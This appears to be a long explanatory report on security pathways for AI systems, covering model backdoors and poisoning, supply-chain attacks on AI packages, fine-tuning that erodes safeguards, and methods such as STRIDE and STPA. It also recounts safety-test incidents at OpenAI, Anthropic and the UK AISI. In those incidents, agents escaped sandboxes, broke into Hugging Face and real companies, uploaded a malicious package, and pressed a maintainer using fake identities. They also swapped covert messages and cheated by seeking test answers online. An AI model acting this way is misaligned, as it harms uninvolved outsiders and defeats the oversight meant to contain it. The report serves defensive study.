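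Checking a document's source can miss a passage that an outsider added to a respectable website. Reading the documents can also miss poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a developer couldn't find the trigger by searching that data.

The other approach is to search the finished model for triggers. Trying every possibility works only for very short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 1,000 tests a second, testing every single word would take 50 seconds, every two-word phrase 29 days, and every three-word phrase about 4,000 years. A developer with access to the weights can search more cleverly, by looking for inputs that change the model's internal workings in suspicious ways. But the results for near-miss phrases suggest that a searcher can learn little from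 the model's answers about how close a guess is to the trigger.

The searcher also has to know what bad behaviour to look for. A search for triggers that make the model comply with requests it should refuse wouldn't reveal a backdoor that makes it approve refunds it shouldn't. If a search finds nothing, that is evidence against backdoors with the kinds of trigger and behaviour it covered, but the model could still have others.

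### Packages that changed under a trusted name

Altering the software around a model can be quicker than altering its weights. The heater company's assistant runs on code packages that other people maintain and distribute through public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, so the company probably runs a lot of code that none of its engineers chose.

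Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that they had obtained the project's publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. Users had assumed that packages published under LiteLLM's name came from the project, which had itself assumed that its scanner was safe to run.

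A bug in the attackers' malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a code editor plug-in installed LiteLLM on one of the company's machines without anyone asking for it. The bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch then found that the new version had no matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository, and reported it to PyPI.

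Accounts differ on how long the versions were available and who was responsible. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk says about three hours, as does an OWASP report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The OWASP report also lists nearly 47,000 downloads and attributes the attack to an autonomous bot, whereas Snyk attributes it to a group called TeamPCP.

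Some users were safe because of how they installed the software. The attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle, according to a LiteLLM statement quoted in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU. The image's dependencies were pinned to exact versions, so a new upload wouldn't replace them automatically. By 30 March, LiteLLM had a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

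*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that somebody compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline on 21 October and published a malicious version to both PyPI and the Docker registry. A customer who had concluded from the March attack that Docker was the safe way to get LiteLLM would have been exposed in October unless they had stayed on an older version.

#### An email tool that added a recipient

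The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send mail through the email service Postmark. Its first 15 versions did only that. The security company Koi found that the next version added one line that copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. The developer had taken the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name.

Users trusted the tool because of its familiar name and clean record. If the heater company had reviewed the fifteenth version line by line, it would have found nothing wrong. Its assistant wouldn't have detected the change in the new version, since the tool still sent each message and reported success. Koi's automated scanner flagged that version because it behaved differently from the old one. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove the copies that people had already installed.

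According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. The fifteen clean versions may have taken only two days, so the dates don't support Koi's account of trust built up over months. Koi's estimate that the tool leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess that treats a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads as separate organisations in active use. Koi sells this kind of scanning, so it has a reason to make the attack sound bigger.

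#### The worms of May and June 2026

The next attacks got past stronger safeguards. Some projects have replaced their build pipeline's permanent publishing password with a short-lived credential issued when the pipeline runs. The pipeline can also attach a signed record, called a provenance attestation, that shows where a package was built.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that the attacker had proposed a harmless-looking code change the day before, which let them plant a tampered file in a store that the release pipeline also used. When the maintainers merged unrelated work, the pipeline loaded the file, and the malware published the packages with the pipeline's own credentials,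 without anyone stealing an npm password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) adds that the attacker hadn't modified the publishing workflow, so checking it for changes would have found nothing.

The attack disproved the assumption that the official pipeline publishes only what the maintainers approved. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, but TanStack's internal alerts did not detect it. TanStack acknowledged that it could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. As with LiteLLM, the attackers' mistakes helped expose the attack, which suggests that known attacks may not be the most competent ones.

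The malware was a worm that used stolen credentials to infect other packages its victims maintained. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages, according to SC Media. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the May attack reports that the packages included the AI company Mistral's Python package.

The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware took limited credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify genuine OpenAI apps, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its products. OpenAI had already begun rolling out a setting that refuses very new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

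In June, attackers using a related worm called Miasma took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. They added malicious steps to the release pipelines of at least 32 packages (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*), bypassing code review (iTnews, *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages*). The packages still carried valid provenance attestations because Red Hat's pipeline had built them. The attestations correctly identified where the packages came from but didn't show whether the pipeline had been compromised.

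Red Hat removed the packages after the compromise became public on 1 June. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the packages were parts of the company's own web console and customers did not need to do anything. Two days later, a variant infected 57 more packages. It ran from a different installation file, so monitors that watched only the usual file missed it.

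SC Media reports that the worms also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor to spread. *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* (Paganini, 2026) reports that GitHub staff had to disable all 73 repositories. Attackers had publicly released the Mini Shai-Hulud code in May, so Miasma may be the work of a copycat.

Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided the March LiteLLM attack and the TanStack attack, since researchers caught both within hours. It might not have helped with postmark-mcp, which ThaiCERT warned about two weeks after the malicious release. Waiting works partly because other people install the package first, or because companies like Koi inspect new versions. A company that waits also has to make exceptions for urgent security fixes, and an obvious tactic for an attacker is to disguise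 a malicious release as one.

### Fine-tuning after the safety tests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attacker. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them again. If the heater company's old tickets nearly always show staff doing what a customer asked, fine-tuning on them rewards compliance and gives the model almost no practice at refusing. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it to. After fine-tuning, the base model's safety results would describe a model the company no longer uses.

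A customer can also do this on purpose through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate version of the model without handing over any weights. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to put backdoors into GPT-3.5 Turbo. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. As with Llama, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data.

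A provider can inspect the uploaded examples before training on them. In the OpenAI experiment, some examples paired harmful questions with harmful answers, and the service still trained the model. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, so OpenAI may well have tightened its checks since. Screening for something like the refund backdoor would be harder, because every doctored ticket could look like normal customer service.

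The provider can also repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned version. These tests would quickly reveal an accidental, general loss of refusals. They would do little to detect a backdoor, because the poisoned models in these experiments kept refusing when the trigger was absent. If the heater company fine-tuned an open model on its own computers, no provider would run either check unless the company arranged it.

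Filters that run outside the model are more robust to fine-tuning because it doesn't change them. Anthropic's classifiers could still block an answer about biological weapons from a model that no longer refused to give one, provided they were running on that version. They wouldn't block an excessive refund, but the heater company could move its refund limit from the system prompt into the payment software, which would reject such a refund whatever phrase the customer had typed.

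## Pathways opened by safety testing and internal use

Developers tend to plan their safeguards around a model's public release, as if danger began then and came from outside users. But staff, contractors and test partners use the model before customers do, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms were one such gap, though the concern there was still that a person might misuse the model. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents even further from the usual threat model, in which models attacked real companies and people during safety tests without anyone trying to misuse them.

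### Why testers switch safeguards off

A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. Testers often switch off the model's filters, because with them on, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or only that the filters work. Safety then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real systems.

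Suppose the heater company wants to know how often a planted instruction gets its assistant to send out the price list. Staff normally approve every attachment, so the testers turn approvals off to see what the assistant attempts. If their test copy still uses the company's real mail server and files, a successful attack during the test leaks the real price list.

Hacking tests are especially hard to contain in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests select for persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Over that many runs, even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur.

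### The service OpenAI's sandboxes could still reach

OpenAI's incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. So that they could install software, OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could reach the internet. The service was OpenAI's own installation of a product called Artifactory.

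Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. A safety process that starts when a company decides to release a model would not have examined the research model.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the package service, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

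The package service failed on 4 July under the agents' activity, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but kept the connection, much as Anthropic's early fixes to its coding agent left Meged other ways in.

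Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold material relevant to their tasks. They obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert about unusual account activity, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

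The decision of 27 June probably seemed more reasonable then than it does now, because scanning a network can look like expected behavior in a hacking test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, since agents in later runs got out through a different flaw. But it would have been a good time to ask what else the package service could reach. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

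The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI drew on their review in its own analysis. OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions online.

### Anthropic's misunderstanding with a test partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. All six runs used environments built by Irregular, an outside test partner. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood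 each other. Neither company knew it was open until the review.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

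Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

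Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within its scope, but it has since added one.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI's August incident report covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and have what a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

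The security team discovered this on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | None | Open |
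| Actual way out | Internal package service | Open connection in a partner's environment | The permitted connection |
| What led to the discovery | Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's own alerts | A search of old transcripts | General security monitoring |
| Time from attack to discovery | 9 days | More than 6 months for the earliest case | Up to 3 days |

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Meta, Google and Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

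There are three plausible explanations for the incidents: faulty infrastructure, faulty model behaviour and an incomplete threat model. Each suggests a different repair.

### Faulty infrastructure

Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI likewise concludes that blocking direct internet access wasn't enough while agents could reach shared services that had their own internet connections.

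Faulty tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

However, infrastructure can't fully explain AISI's case. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and some took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. All 122 runs had internet access, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of the remaining 44. Some of those five may have been less capable hackers,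 but internet access alone was clearly not enough to cause unsanctioned actions.

### Faulty model behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that nothing around them was real, and they often repeated this in their written reasoning.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It now describes two faults, which are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript with the evidence edited. Stronger evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had seemed to behave better because it stopped its attack, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic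 says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

AISI ran a similar experiment on its own incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took the summary from which the agent resumed its work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

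Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have done better partly because it recognised more often that someone was testing its alignment. Mythos 5 seems unusually prone to attacking. When Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

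These replays were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was now correct. That makes it hard to know how it would treat a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, since models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they aren't.

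When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. The research model had also trained while a fault in the package service let agents exchange messages and reach the internet. During that training, the model may have learned some of the behaviour it later used to exploit the fault.

OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This result is reassuring about customer use, but capability tests usually omit these protections.

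### An incomplete threat model

Anyone can say after a surprise that the threat model was incomplete, but the claim is more convincing if the testers already had the information they needed. OpenAI had it by 27 June, when its responders knew that agents were using the package service to get around the network. AISI knew that its agents had internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

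The case against Anthropic is weaker, because it wrongly believed that the connection was closed, which is different from overlooking a pathway. But a better threat model would have covered what would happen if the isolation failed. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had hardened its own systems and expanded its monitoring of internal agents, but it says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

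A threat model built around a hostile person would probably miss all of these incidents. Each began with a task the safety team had written or commissioned, and the people harmed were outsiders who had no dealings with the model. Anthropic notes that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing in it is real. OpenAI now says organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction.

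The evidence supports all three explanations, but their importance varies by case. Infrastructure matters most in Anthropic's cases, since closing one connection would have prevented them. At AISI, the connection was working as planned, so the model's behaviour and the outdated risk judgement explain more. I think any account of what happened at OpenAI should include the incomplete threat model, because it explains why people who had seen the warning signs let the tests continue.

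The organisations mostly combine the explanations. By the end of August, Anthropic was attributing its incidents to both a failure of operational security and the two faults in its models. OpenAI's fixes cover containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

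Much of the evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people explain them. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR's investigators wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Two other METR publications from the autumn are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR's report of 5 November covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research.

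### What the testers changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests had run. It now bars high-risk test agents from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, and puts two independent layers of network isolation around them. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, now also covers training and tests. OpenAI expects response teams to pause the activity behind an alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the default of 27 June. OpenAI says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

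Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier that blocks an action if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- keep tests offline by default, and verify this before each one
- confirm that every challenge has a solution
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test
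- state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access")

Changing the wording takes almost no effort. If the isolation fails, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think real systems are simulated, but the instruction still applies.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It had also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

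Monitors can share a weakness with the models they monitor. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. If a company had used only the after-the-fact monitors, both the model and the monitor would have failed for the same reason.

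### Staff who use unreleased models

Employees also use new models for ordinary work, and may do so for months before release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found that three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, were responsible for much of Anthropic's accelerated research. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

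An agent that writes an AI developer's code needs access to that code, and perhaps to the machines that run it. If it exceeds its instructions, it could damage the developer's systems, or somebody else's, without any attacker involved. A threat model based on public release would treat this internal use as safe, because outsiders can't send requests to a model they can't reach.

Developers also know least about a model when they first use it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of agents based on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day is very short for such a review, because a single agent run could last longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents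 each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its later Siren test gives some reason for caution, because models misused off-limits resources during tasks unrelated to hacking. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful but forbidden resources within reach. Mythos 5 misused these resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, compared with 0.6 to 1.6% for the newer models. Explicit rules reduced the attempts. The rates don't show how often this happens in daily work, and taking a forbidden file is much less serious than attacking a stranger.

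Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or behind classifiers that block dangerous actions. After the incidents, it extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. At the end of August, it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

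## Methods for listing pathways before an attack

OpenAI learned how much its agents could do with the package service after they had done it. Someone with an accurate diagram of the research network could have asked what the agents could do with the service months earlier, in a few meetings. There are several established ways to examine a system on paper and list what could go wrong. Software security teams usually trace how data moves through the system. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation look at who or what controls each part of a system, and when a command could be dangerous. A developer can also ask outsiders to look for harms missing from its finished safety argument.

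### Following the data through the email assistant

Data-flow analysis starts with a diagram of a system's components, with arrows for the data that passes between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that have no particular reason to trust each other. Microsoft advises teams to diagram the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify it. The heater company's diagram would therefore include the scheduling plug-in, even if it was connected after the official design was written.

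Data enters the assistant across a boundary at each of the five entry points in the company's table. There is a sixth crossing on the way out, where the assistant's mail leaves the company. At each crossing, the analyst asks six questions about spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, whose initials spell STRIDE. For the crossing where customers' email enters the model's input, the answers might be:

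| Category | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could somebody pass as somebody else? | A sentence in a complaint passes for an instruction from staff |
| Tampering | Could somebody alter something? | A customer edits the quoted part of a reply so that the company seems to have promised a refund |
| Repudiation | Could somebody deny what they did? | The log has only the staff member's name on the theft, and the competitor claims to have sent an ordinary complaint |
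| Information disclosure | Could somebody see what they shouldn't? | The assistant mails out the price list |
| Denial of service | Could somebody stop the system from working? | One email ties up the assistant all day |
| Elevation of privilege | Could somebody gain powers they don't have? | A stranger with no account makes use of the staff member's file permissions |

Four of these answers describe parts of the same theft. In a separate article applying STRIDE to AI systems, the security company Sophos also puts prompt injection under more than one heading. This overlap does little harm, since the aim is to find pathways and they don't have to be classified correctly. Asking about denial of service also reveals the email that ties up the assistant, a pathway that had no column in the fifteen-cell table.

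Six questions at six crossings make 36, which people who know the system could probably get through in a few days. The next table takes the fifteen example pathways from the company's original table and gives the question that would most easily lead an analyst to each one:

| Entry point | Data leak | Unauthorised action | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Information disclosure | Spoofing | Doubtful |
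| Third-party content | Spoofing | Elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Tool | Information disclosure | Elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Training data | Information disclosure | Tampering | None |
| Software or operator | Tampering | None | None |

That is eleven out of fifteen, with one doubtful case, the employee who gets instructions for bypassing a safety cut-out. Sophos groups jailbreaking with spoofing and information disclosure, but this employee isn't posing as anyone, and the instructions may not be secret.

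The three pathways that STRIDE misses are old tickets containing repair advice that engineers have since withdrawn, an administrator turning off approvals, and an engineer deleting a rule from the system prompt. Nobody breaks in or exceeds their rights in these cases, and none of STRIDE's six questions is about accidents or changes that staff are entitled to make.

The gap is easy to overlook because the analyst would still fill in those three cells. Under training data and dangerous advice, for example, an analyst asking about tampering would list an attacker who plants false repair advice in the tickets. The company could then check every ticket for tampering, find none, and still train its assistant to recommend a repair that its own engineers consider unsafe.

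The analyst must also decide which pathways to deal with first. A common method is to rank them by the product of impact and likelihood. Microsoft warns against this for very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It suggests setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. At 50,000 replies a year, the heater company's assistant would take 20 years to reach a million replies, so the warning matters more to the company that supplies its model.

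### Catalogues of known attacks

Catalogues of known attacks include pathways that few people at a heater company would guess, such as an attacker's instruction placed in the description of a tool. The main ones for AI are MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists of top risks, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. An analyst can go through a catalogue and check where each attack would fit on the system diagram.

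A catalogue contains only what somebody has already seen or imagined. Sophos wrote its article while OWASP was still drafting its first list for language models. The article covers poisoned datasets and stolen models, among other things, but not poisoned tool descriptions or poisoned agent memory, so a team that used it as a checklist today would miss both. An analyst who asked the spoofing question about everything the plug-in sends to the model might have thought of tool poisoning before anyone published it.

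Regular updates help a public catalogue cover new techniques, but some pathways don't involve a technique. For example, no such catalogue could have listed Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms, because they were specific to one company's arrangements.

### When sending an email is unsafe

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harms and works back to the commands that could cause them. It is based on work by Nancy Leveson of MIT, who treats accidents as failures of control. In her view, a system can cause harm even when every component does what its designers intended. The theft of the price list is an example, since none of the safeguards malfunctioned.

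*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. First, the analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean a dangerous state. For the heater company, one loss is an injured customer, and a corresponding hazard is a customer who keeps using a dangerous heater because nobody has warned her. Reversing the hazard gives a system-wide rule that the company must warn customers whose heaters are dangerous.

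Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back. At the heater company, managers set rules for the engineers, who configure the assistant. Staff give the assistant requests and approve its drafts. The assistant tells the mail server to send messages and the plug-in to book repairs. Drafts, delivery failures and customers' complaints come back. The drawing alone can show that when the assistant sends the price list to the competitor, the staff member gets her summary of the morning's mail but no notice that anything went out.

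In the third stage, the analysts take each order, or control action, and ask four questions about when it would be unsafe. For "send email", they might answer:

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if it is not provided? | A customer writes that her heater smells of gas, and the assistant sends no warning to turn it off |
| What if it is provided wrongly? | The assistant sends the price list to a competitor, or sends withdrawn repair advice to a customer |
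| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The assistant tells a customer that her heater is safe before the engineer has reported back |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The assistant starts to warn 400 owners of a recalled heater and stops after 150 |

The duration question makes sense for a mailing but little sense for a single email. Only the theft of the price list needs an attacker. The missing gas warning doesn't fit any of the fifteen cells because it is an omission, and all three harms in that table come from something the assistant does.

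In the last stage, the analysts work out how each unsafe case could come about, which gives them loss scenarios. An article by Google engineers for USENIX, a computing association, sorts these scenarios into four kinds. For the missing gas warning, they could be:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The assistant treats the message as a duplicate of an earlier complaint and ignores it.
- The controller gets wrong information, or none. A note in the assistant's memory records that a colleague has already phoned the customer, but nobody has.
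- The order never arrives. The assistant requests the email, but the wrapper drops the request because of a daily sending limit.
- The thing under control behaves wrongly. The mail server accepts the warning and holds it until Monday.

The false note could be a colleague's mistake, or an attacker could have planted it through an email. The company could address both possibilities by requiring the phone system to confirm the call before the assistant skips a warning. The analysts can therefore protect against an attack on the assistant's memory even if they never thought of one.

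The same four questions also lead to the pathways that STRIDE missed. "Turn off approvals" and "delete a rule" are orders from the company's own people, so they belong in the control structure. The withdrawn repair advice is a case of missing information, because the engineers who withdraw advice have no way to tell the people who choose the training data.

STPA can also miss pathways. Analysts might see nothing wrong with a plug-in that secretly keeps copies of customer details, because it can still take every order and report every booking correctly. At best, they would list a tampered software library as a reason for the assistant to behave wrongly, without identifying how an attacker would get it installed. Someone following the data would be more likely to find both problems.

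### What STPA has found so far

Mylius mainly argues that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, including human and organisational ones. He points out that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but don't describe a systematic way to identify hazards. He tested the method on one published sketch of a safety case and found causes that the sketch didn't address.

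This demonstration can't show that STPA does better than the alternatives. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. A controlled test would have a second team analyze the same system for the same number of hours without STPA, and then compare the two lists. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find these causes just as well. He recommends that an AI company assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat model, compare the results with the risks it already knows about, and track the cost.

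The best evidence that STPA works on software comes from Google, which uses it to prevent outages. Mylius cites a pilot that Google published in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done beforehand. That is a large benefit for so little work, but Google made this judgement in hindsight, when the cause of an outage is easier to find.

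An outage at Google shows what the method is good at. Google has software that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021, this software received wrong figures for an important service and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had looked closely at how the software calculated quotas, but they understood much less about where its figures came from.

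Such gaps in information seem to be common. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that teams new to STPA often discover these gaps as soon as they draw their control structure. In one case, a drawing with only four boxes was enough. Most of Google's control structures have 10 to 15 boxes, while its data-flow diagrams can have more than 100. According to the USENIX article, such data-flow diagrams are nearly always incomplete or out of date. They also don't show which component controls which, so it's hard to know where to start looking.

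The USENIX article reports that later analyses took weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. It doesn't report how many of those an ordinary design review would have found. Google's pilot and later analyses were also about reliability, so they provide little evidence of how well STPA works against an attacker who changes methods after each failure.

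*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller use of STPA, on a programme that curates training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to about 50 hours of work between them. The presentation calls the result accurate but not exhaustive.

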